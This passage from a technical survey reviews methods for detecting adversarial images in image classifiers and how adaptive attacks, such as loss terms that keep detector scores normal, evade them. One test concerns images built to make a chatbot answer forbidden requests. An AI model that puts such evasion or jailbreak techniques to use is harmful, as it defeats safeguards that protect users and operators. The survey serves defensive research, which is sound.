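| MagNet | 0% | 55% | 72% |

KoALA+ was the most consistent of the three. It needs no adversarial images for training, and the basic detector increased the time to process a batch of 128 images only from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds. However, the system correctly labelled and accepted only 87% of clean images, compared with 95% for the original network. The defender also has to fine-tune the network first, because otherwise the two distances disagree on most clean images.

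High detection rates can also be misleading. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version of the detector with three distances caught more attacks than the version with two. But Li and Shoukry found that the attacks had scrambled the features so badly that the class predicted from each distance was almost random, so the network's lack of robustness was helping the detector.

The theorem is also weaker than a smoothing certificate because its limit applies to changes in the features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. A guarantee for an actual image would need a proven limit on how far a change in the pixels can move the features. The attacker also need not stay within the 3/16 limit. The reported detection rates come from standard attacks at no more than half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. To fine-tune the network, Li and Shoukry replaced the feature count with a smooth approximation that has a gradient, and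 an attacker could use the same approximation to push both distances towards one wrong class.

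## Can a second model detect adversarial images?

Proximity defences test for a difference that their designers specified in advance. A defender can instead train a second model on legitimate and adversarial images to learn the difference. These auxiliary (or "subordinate") models usually detect the attacks in their training set but often miss others, and attackers who knew about the models have evaded most of them.

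### Four places for the detector

- Inside the classifier: Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, add one class to the classifier's list. A digit classifier then has an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial".
- In front of the classifier: Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, train a separate network that receives only the pixels and answers "clean" or "adversarial".
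- Attached to a hidden layer: Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, add a small network that branches off partway through the classifier and reads the values there.
- Ahead of a repair step: *ReabsNet* (2017) uses its detector, called a "guardian network", to decide which images need repair before classification.

All four need adversarial images for training, so the defender has to choose which attacks to generate. Metzen and colleagues' procedure is typical:

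1. Train the classifier on legitimate images in the usual way.
2. Attack it to make an adversarial version of every training image, which doubles the size of the set.
3. Label the originals 0 and the adversarial versions 1.
4. Freeze the classifier's parameters and train the small network to output the probability that an image is adversarial.

Gong and colleagues use the same kind of training set, but their detector takes the pixels as input. Grosse and colleagues instead retrain the whole classifier, with two legitimate images for every adversarial one. This lowered its accuracy on clean MNIST images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The separate and attached detectors leave the classifier's answers unchanged.

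### Detection rates in the designers' tests

Gong and colleagues' detector correctly classified at least 99% of both clean and FGSM images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Metzen and colleagues tested theirs on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 90% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%, although people could not see the perturbations.

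Grosse and colleagues attacked their finished eleven-class network on MNIST. It flagged at least 99.78% of the FGSM images with budgets of 0.2 or more, but only 83.76% of the images made with JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels. The network assigned a wrong digit to most of the other JSMA images. FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class, so it may have pushed many images into the "adversarial" class. JSMA always aimed at one of the ten digits, which makes it the more informative test.

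### Attacks missing from the training set

A detector can miss almost all adversarial images when the attack changes only slightly. Gong and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with FGSM images at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. It caught nearly all FGSM images at that budget and at larger ones, but only 0.3% of those at 0.01. Detectors trained on only FGSM or only JSMA images also did poorly on the other attack. Training on both gave more than 99% accuracy on each.

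Gong and colleagues compare the two attacks to two datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10 does badly on images of house numbers, but one trained on both datasets can classify both. On this view, the detector learns the traces of particular attacks rather than a property that all adversarial images share.

Metzen and colleagues found a less extreme pattern. They trained a detector on each of several attacks and tested it on the others, using ten classes from ImageNet. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of images that the detector classified correctly:

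| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM (L2) | Trained on DeepFool (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 63% | 89% |
| BIM (L∞) | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| BIM (L2) | 66% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 61% | 78% | 81% |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 80% | 69% | 91% |

Detectors trained on DeepFool worked well against every attack here, probably because DeepFool's perturbations are small and hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to other attacks. As in Gong and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on small perturbations handled larger ones much better than the reverse.

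*ReabsNet* also reports that its guardian detected attacks it had not seen in training. But defenders can badly overestimate a detector if they train or test it only on weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own attack and wrongly flagged 28% of legitimate images.

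The two other detectors did worse on CIFAR-10, though their designers had not claimed that they were robust to this attack on that dataset. To catch 70% of the attacked images, they had to flag 40% of the legitimate ones. The attacker in these tests did not know that a detector existed.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Gong and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the detector. They took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again to fool the detector. The detector still flagged every one, so they concluded that it was robust. When they used the same attack on clean images, the detector flagged nearly all of them, which they did not regard as a problem. Both results make sense if the detector responds to the pattern that the attack leaves, because each round of the attack adds more of that pattern.

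A better attack looks for a single perturbation that fools both networks. Metzen and colleagues built one that tries to maximise

(1 − σ) · L_classifier(x′, y) + σ · L_detector(x′, "adversarial")

L_detector is high when the detector classifies the image as legitimate, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than guessing. These perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

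Carlini and Wagner evaded all three detectors as part of their study of ten. The table compares the average L2 perturbation their attack needed with and without each detector:

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Perturbation without detector | Perturbation with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
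| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |

On MNIST, the informed attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10–13% larger than before. The increase was 34% for Metzen and colleagues' detector, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.227 still changes each value by only about one brightness step if spread evenly. The altered images looked the same as the originals.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of Grosse and colleagues' defence on different images, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting images on the original. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network, and the average perturbation rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. Against Metzen and colleagues' detector, 84% of the images transferred between two copies, and larger perturbations raised this to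 98%.

*ReabsNet* leaves open what happens when the attacker knows the guardian's design and parameters. An image that the guardian accepts never reaches the repair step, so repair could not help against it.

### Why the detector inherits the weakness

A learned detector is itself a classifier with two classes, usually a neural network trained by the same methods as the one it protects. It also has gradients that an attacker can follow. Carlini and Wagner exploited this by combining the two networks into a single classifier with one extra class. For a classifier with N classes and logits Z_i, and a detector whose output D is positive for "adversarial", the combined scores are

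G_i = Z_i for the N ordinary classes, and G_(N+1) = (D + 1) · max_j Z_j

Suppose the classifier's logits are 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". If D is 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 1.5 × 6 = 9, so the system flags the image. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores only 3, and the system outputs "cat". An attacker who wants the output to be "dog" can run an ordinary targeted attack on G. If it succeeds, the classifier outputs "dog" and the detector accepts the image.

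A separate detector therefore gives the attacker much the same problem as Grosse and colleagues' eleventh class. The extra network may make the attacker's search a little harder, but ordinary training does not keep its decision boundary away from the images. Of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study, those that used another network or extra network layers were the least effective.

### Harder training, or invariants across layers

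One response is to train the detector against attackers who know about it. Metzen and colleagues generated new adversarial images throughout training, using their joint attack on the current detector with σ drawn at random each time. The resulting detector's accuracy on a mixture of clean images and successful attacks stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy on ordinary adversarial images, so their figures do not apply to this version. But Metzen and colleagues tested it at a budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

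Another response is to train the detector without adversarial images, so that it does not depend on the defender's choice of attack. NIC (neural-network invariant checking) uses legitimate images to learn which values are usual at each layer of the classifier and which values usually follow from one layer to the next. It flags an image that breaks either of these regularities, called invariants, so an attacker has to keep several layers looking normal at once.

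*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a similar detector, which learns the distribution of hidden values for natural images. The survey reports state-of-the-art results against black-box and grey-box attacks. These results do not cover an attacker with full knowledge, who could add a term to the attack's loss that penalises abnormal hidden values.

### FeatureLens: 51 measurements of the image

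*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers and trains a small classifier on them, with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters. Nine of the numbers describe how the image's detail is spread over coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a set of normal ones. The method doesn't use the hidden values of the classifier being defended.

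Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when training and testing used the same attack, and between about 86% and 99.6% when the test used a different one. The best version averaged about 95%, but that average includes a mixed test set containing some images from the training attack. Yang and colleagues say they kept DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images, for testing only, but they also report results for detectors trained on it. This makes their claims about that dataset hard to interpret.

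The tests did not include an adaptive attack. The FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks targeted image classifiers, and none was designed to keep the 51 numbers normal. Yang and colleagues prove that a simple boundary can separate a clean image from its adversarial version, but their proof constructs a new boundary for each pair. Any two different points can be separated this way, so the proof does not show that one detector will work for all images or that an attacker cannot evade it.

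Smaller perturbations were again harder to detect. In a test on images altered to make a chatbot answer forbidden requests, detection accuracy was 98.2% when the perturbation size was unlimited and 86.8% when it was limited to 16/255, which is still twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### GraphRectify: moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's hidden values stops working when the defender replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to move a detector to a new classifier without retraining all of it. Their detector takes values from four depths of the classifier and passes them to a small network that learns how they relate. When the classifier changes, the defender keeps this small network fixed and trains only the parts that translate the new classifier's values into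 a form it can use, with the old classifier's values for the same image as a guide.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this with four adaptive attacks at 8/255, each aimed at the classifier and the detector together. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over all their tests, was as follows:

| Detector for the new classifier | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Old detector, moved without adaptation | 0.299 |
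| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |

The unadapted detector did worse than guessing. GraphRectify's advantage depended on having enough data; with 1% of the training images, training from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). At its standard threshold, GraphRectify classified 70.8% of images correctly.

These figures may be too high, because one-step FGSM evaded the detector more successfully than the longer attacks. The area was 0.836 under FGSM, 0.874 under PGD with 20 steps and 0.912 under an attack with 100 steps. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign. A possible cause is that the attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The classifier's loss can rise without limit, but the reward for evasion cannot, so a long attack may keep raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label instead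 of evading the detector. Metzen and colleagues' results also depended strongly on this balance, and a better test would vary it.

### Signature-guided training

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed a detector that uses a second classifier, the verifier, to check the original classifier's answer. The verifier starts as a copy of the original. If the original classifies an image as a truck but the verifier gives "truck" a low probability, the system rejects the image. A separate threshold for each class keeps the false positive rate near 5%.

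The verifier trains on images that fool the original classifier, mislead the current verifier and produce hidden values typical of the wrong class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical values an "activation signature". As in ordinary adversarial training, the verifier has to recover the correct label from these images. The signatures are used only during training.

Every detector in the comparison faced an adaptive attack designed for it. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepted:

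| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four simpler detectors, PGD at 8/255 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, PGD at 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, Carlini–Wagner-type attack, L2 norm up to 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier did much better than the simpler detectors, which relied on the classifier's confidence or hidden values, but more than half of the PGD attacks still got past it. Two other L∞ attacks, not used in training, gave almost the same results as PGD. The L2 attack did far better on two of the datasets, although its budget was six times what RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

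The improvement comes from the adversarial training, not the signatures. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the signatures, the verifier accepted 51.1% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, down from 57.2%, although its clean accuracy also fell. When they removed the adversarial training instead, it accepted 99.8%. This training is close to Mądry and colleagues' method, but it is applied to a second network so that the first can stay unchanged.

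### Adding a detector to an existing system

Like pre-processing, a separate or attached detector can protect a classifier that the defender cannot retrain. The check can also be quick. FeatureLens needs only the image and a very small model, and the verifier system took about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. GraphRectify needs more computation because it has to run the old classifier alongside the new one.

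Learned detectors suit systems that mostly face known attacks from people who have not studied the defence. The defender can collect new kinds of adversarial images and add them to the training set, as Gong and colleagues did with FGSM and JSMA. Metzen and colleagues suggest that when the detector flags an image, a face-recognition system could have a person check the identity, and a partly autonomous machine could hand over control.

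## Can statistical tests detect adversarial images?

Statistical tests start from the distribution of legitimate images, unlike learned detectors, which depend on the attacks in their training set. Some tests compare a whole batch of images with legitimate ones, and others score one image at a time. Both kinds did well in their designers' experiments, but later work found that several of the measured differences were due to particular attacks or to the MNIST digits, not to adversarial images in general.

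### Comparing two batches

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues start with two sets of images, one known to be legitimate and one suspicious, and test whether both could come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes the average of a function f over each set and looks for the f that makes the two averages differ most:

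MMD(X, Y) = max over f of [ (1/n) Σ f(x_i) − (1/m) Σ f(y_j) ]

With a suitable family of functions, there is no need to try them one by one, because the squared MMD depends only on how similar pairs of images are:

MMD² ≈ average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The kernel k is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The MMD is therefore near zero when images are as similar across the two sets as within them.

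Two legitimate batches also differ a little by chance. A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance can produce:

1. Compute the MMD of the two batches and call it a.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, deal them into two new batches of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD of at least a.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, conclude that the batches come from different distributions.

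Suppose each image is a single number and the difference between the batch averages stands in for the MMD. The legitimate images are 1, 2 and 3, and the suspicious ones are 6, 7 and 8, so the difference is 5. There are 20 ways to split the six images into two batches of three, and only two of them (the original split and the same split with the batches swapped) give a difference of 5. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high to reject, even though the batches do not overlap. With four images in each batch there are 70 splits, and an equally clear separation gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

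Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as confidently detected if the test rejected all 200 random batches. On MNIST, this required batches of 50 images for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. An attack on a decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier, changed only about one pixel per image and was not confidently detected even in batches of 500. The test accepted about 95% of legitimate batches, as expected with a threshold of 0.05.

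The p-value applies to the whole batch, not to individual images. If 10 of 50 images are adversarial, a low p-value indicates that something is wrong but does not identify which ten to remove. Testing one image at a time does not help, since a single point gives very little information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues tried this and similar outlier tests and found that many could not give confident results for images, so they added the extra "adversarial" class to their classifier.

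A low p-value does not prove an attack either. In their measurements, the MMD from the training digits was 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.60 for strongly perturbed FGSM images and 1.02 for digits that were only blurred. An out-of-focus camera could therefore also produce a low p-value.

### A second attempt at the batch test

Carlini and Wagner ran the MMD test on images from their own attack, without trying to evade it. The test missed batches of 100 MNIST images, and on CIFAR-10 it missed a batch of 10,000, the entire test set.

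*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to how researchers had used the test. The usual kernel compares raw pixels, which is a poor way to judge whether photographs are similar, and nobody had tuned its width. The shuffling also assumes that the images are independent. An attacker who makes four adversarial images from each photograph breaks that assumption, and the test can then raise too many false alarms.

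Their version compares values from the classifier's second-to-last layer as well as pixels. It tunes the kernel on one part of the suspicious batch and tests the rest. It replaces shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence between images. On batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, it had the highest detection rate of the tests compared for each of the six attacks. It also worked when the features came from a network other than the one attacked.

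Gao and colleagues then attacked their own test by adding its statistic to the attack's loss. The test still detected the adversarial batches, and only 61% of the images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. They argue that an attacker cannot target the final kernel, because the defender tunes it on the batch itself. But an attacker could try to imitate the tuning, and the experiment targeted only a fixed version of the kernel, so the result is provisional. They intend the test for screening datasets bought from outside annotators, where the buyer has hundreds of images to test at once.

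### Density in the last hidden layer

A system that has to accept or reject each image as it arrives needs a score for single images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two. The first, kernel density, measures how closely training images with the predicted label t surround the image in the network's last hidden layer:

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

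The sum runs over X_t, the training images with label t, and φ is the output of the last hidden layer. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.02. The detector flags images with a low density. (Carlini and Wagner and the survey by Machado and colleagues both print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant images the largest weight.)

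On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that the density fell for 92% of images altered with the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. When Carlini and Wagner used their L2 version, which needs much smaller perturbations, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. The two experiments also used different networks, but lower density can't be a general property of adversarial images if the density sometimes rises instead.

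On MNIST, the detector did catch the L2 attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial image, then continued the search with an extra term in the loss:

max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0)

They set τ to the median of −log K over the training images, so the term disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half of them. The attack worked, but the average L2 perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, also succeeded, with perturbations of the same size.

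### Uncertainty under dropout

Feinman and colleagues' second score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in the network. Keeping it on after training gives slightly different probabilities each time the network classifies the same image. Their score is the variance of these outputs over T runs:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖y_i‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σ y_i‖²

Here y_i is the list of class probabilities in run i, and T was 50. If two runs both give 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.3 and 0.7, U is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. The detector flags images with a high U.

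The uncertainty and density scores respond to different properties of an image. When Feinman and colleagues ran the iterative attack BIM on CIFAR-10 and stopped it at the first error, uncertainty rose for 83% of the images. When they let it continue well past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4%, though density fell for 99%. High uncertainty therefore mainly indicates that an image is close to the boundary, and an attacker can avoid this by moving the image further past it.

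Feinman and colleagues trained a detector combining both scores on adversarial images from several attacks. Its area under the ROC curve, averaged over those same attacks, was 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the uncertainty score failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. It treated the detector's output as an extra class, which gave the search a badly scaled loss. They then drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one perturbation that fooled them all. This succeeded 98% of the time. The table shows what evading each score cost in L2 perturbation:

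| Score | Dataset | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Perturbation without detector | Perturbation with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | MNIST | Yes (no rate given) | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | No | – | – |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors they studied that was not completely broken. It makes a white-box attack about as hard as a transfer attack, since the perturbation has to work on networks the attacker does not know exactly. But they could not see their attack's perturbation of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which is about five brightness steps per value if spread evenly.

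### Principal components and the edges of MNIST

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, then the directions of next most variation, and so on. The last components usually describe faint detail. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, suspected that adversarial images contain too much of it. They centred the training images around zero, decomposed the covariance matrix as C = UΣVᵀ, and transformed each image x into

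z = Σ^(−1/2) · Uᵀ · x

This "whitening" expresses the image in terms of its components and divides each one by its standard deviation in the training set. If a component has a standard deviation of 0.001, a change of 0.01 becomes 10. The detector computes the variance of the last entries of z (from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10) and flags images with a high variance.

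The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 for FGSM images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST and about 0.93 on the other two. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make adversarial images with a normal variance. They failed for every MNIST image they tried and for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Every FGSM image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average of clean images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around the digits. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero, so the last 74 components, which consist mostly of those pixels, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. Any attack that changes border pixels therefore produces an enormous value after whitening. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean images and images from their attack. On MNIST, an attacker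 can restrict the perturbation to the earlier components and leave the last ones unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel had only added a penalty to their existing attack, whereas this attack excludes the last components from the search.

Using the network's features instead of pixels did not make detection reliable. Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied principal component analysis to the hidden layers and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the image. The first classifier caught 80% of images from an early attack with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, it caught 62% but wrongly flagged 37% of legitimate images. The whole chain flagged 92% of legitimate MNIST images and 98% of those from CIFAR-10.

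### Mahalanobis distance to the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that takes the spread of the features into account. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score of an image is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (f(x) − μ_c)

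This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an image is 0.5 away from the average in both. The first feature adds 0.25 to the squared distance and the second adds 25, because a deviation of 0.5 is much more unusual for that feature.

The full detector computes M at several layers, after nudging the image slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separates normal from abnormal images more clearly. A logistic regression trained on legitimate and adversarial images then weights the layers. Lee and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and with one that combined kernel density and the classifier's highest probability. The table gives areas under the ROC curve:

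| Detector | Trained on | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and probability | Same attack | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| LID | Same attack | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Density and probability | FGSM only | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| LID | FGSM only | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

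A score of 0.162 is far worse than guessing, so what that detector had learned from FGSM was systematically wrong for BIM. The Mahalanobis detector generalised much better, although its score for DeepFool also dropped.

The success of Mahalanobis distance may have little to do with the classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class averages with one average for all images and lost only two or three points on most CIFAR-10 attacks. Removing the nine strongest principal components of the features slightly improved this simpler version in most cases, so much of the signal seems to lie in directions where legitimate images vary less.

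Researchers still use the method for comparison, as in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). But the distance has a gradient, so an attacker can reduce the distance by adding it to the loss. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) did this on CIFAR-10 and lowered the detection rate from 100% to 0%, even for a second detector that the defender had fitted to different data. Those images were unusual in having large changes, with an L2 norm of about 12, that the classifier ignored. The experiment shows that an attacker can control the distance, but it doesn't show how much larger an ordinary perturbation would have to be to avoid detection.

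### Scores from diffusion models, noise and masks

Newer scores often use a diffusion model to describe what legitimate images look like. The expected perturbation score (2023) adds different amounts of noise to an image and averages the directions in which the model would move the noisy versions to make them more probable. It then uses the MMD, a measure designed for batches, to test a single image by comparing this average with those of legitimate images.

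*DiffDefense* (2023) uses a simpler score, a diffusion model's error in reconstructing the image. The error was lower for clean images, and the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.99 for five attacks, including AutoAttack. An attacker could still try to lower this error, as with MagNet's autoencoders. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) notes that better detectors often take longer per image and still struggle with adversarial images from generative models.

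Other recent scores measure how stable the prediction is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and classify it at each position. Their score is the average entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

H(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i ( −Σ_j p_ij · log₂ p_ij )

Here p_ij is the probability of class j with the square at position i. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. The default threshold is 0.1, so an image passes only if the classifier gives its top class a probability of about 0.99, on average.

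With a 7-by-7 square and equal numbers of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the detector classified 96% of images correctly for JSMA, 90% for DeepFool, 76% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM. These results imply false positive rates of about 23% for PGD and 56% for BIM, even though Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack separately. The method also needs an accurate classifier. When the classifier was 81% accurate instead of 96%, the detector's accuracy on JSMA fell to 78%.

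PGD and BIM push images further past the decision boundary than DeepFool does, so covering part of such an image often doesn't change the wrong label. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same weakness in dropout uncertainty. Li and colleagues did not test an attack designed to keep H low. They compare their 76% for PGD with about 47% for adversarial training, but the first figure is the share of correct "clean" and "adversarial" verdicts, while the second is the share of correct class labels under attack.

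*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds random noise to medical scans and measures how much the prediction changes. It argues that the method resists adaptive attacks because perturbations that still work under noise are hard to make. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout gives reason to doubt this, since they found perturbations that worked despite the randomness just by averaging the loss over random versions of the network.

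### Setting the false positive rate

As with DkNN and MagNet, a defender can set the false positive rate of most of these tests using only legitimate images. In a batch test, the p-value threshold sets this rate, so with a threshold of 0.05, someone who tests 20 legitimate batches a day should expect about one false alarm a day.

Many of the basic scores also need no adversarial images. These include the original MMD test, kernel density, dropout uncertainty, the principal-component test and the Mahalanobis distance at a single layer. The combined detectors with the best published results do need them, because Feinman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used adversarial images to weight their scores.

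The same scores can catch images that are unsuitable for the classifier but not adversarial. Lee and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and then tested photographs of house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 96% of them when tuned with some house numbers and 76% when tuned with FGSM images instead. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence flagged 32%.

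## Is detecting an adversarial image easier than classifying it correctly?

Any advantage that detection has over correct classification is limited, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an image, not identify what the image shows. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that works up to some perturbation budget can turn it into a classifier that works up to half that budget, although the classifier would be far too slow to use.

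### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

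Suppose a detector is robust on a photograph of a cat at 8/255, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within 4/255 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

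The result is always "cat":

- If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is correct, because the image is within 8/255 of the original.
- If the detector rejects it, the search will find something, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the altered image and the detector accepts the original.
- The search may find a different accepted image first. That image is at most 4/255 from the altered one, which is at most 4/255 from the original, so it is at most 8/255 from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is still "cat".

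The same argument works for any ε and any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the L2 and L∞ distances. The new classifier's clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier impractical because no known fast method is guaranteed to find an accepted image when the detector is a neural network. ReabsNet's repair step similarly searches for an accepted image, but the proof guarantees a correct label only if the detector is robust.

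Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Suppose the classifier mislabels an altered image that is up to ε from the original. The image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly, because it makes no errors within ε/2 of the original. The altered image therefore has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it, and the defender rejects it.

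Allowing a defence to reject images therefore doubles the perturbation size it can withstand at the same robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so it could be turned into a slow detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. However, this detector would also reject or mislabel the other 21% of clean images.

Certified defences fit this pattern closely. One classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector that is fast enough to run has 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier has 33% and the detector has 32%.

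### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted them all from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported 5% ordinary errors, 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 budget of 4, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

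For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows some of them:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
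| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

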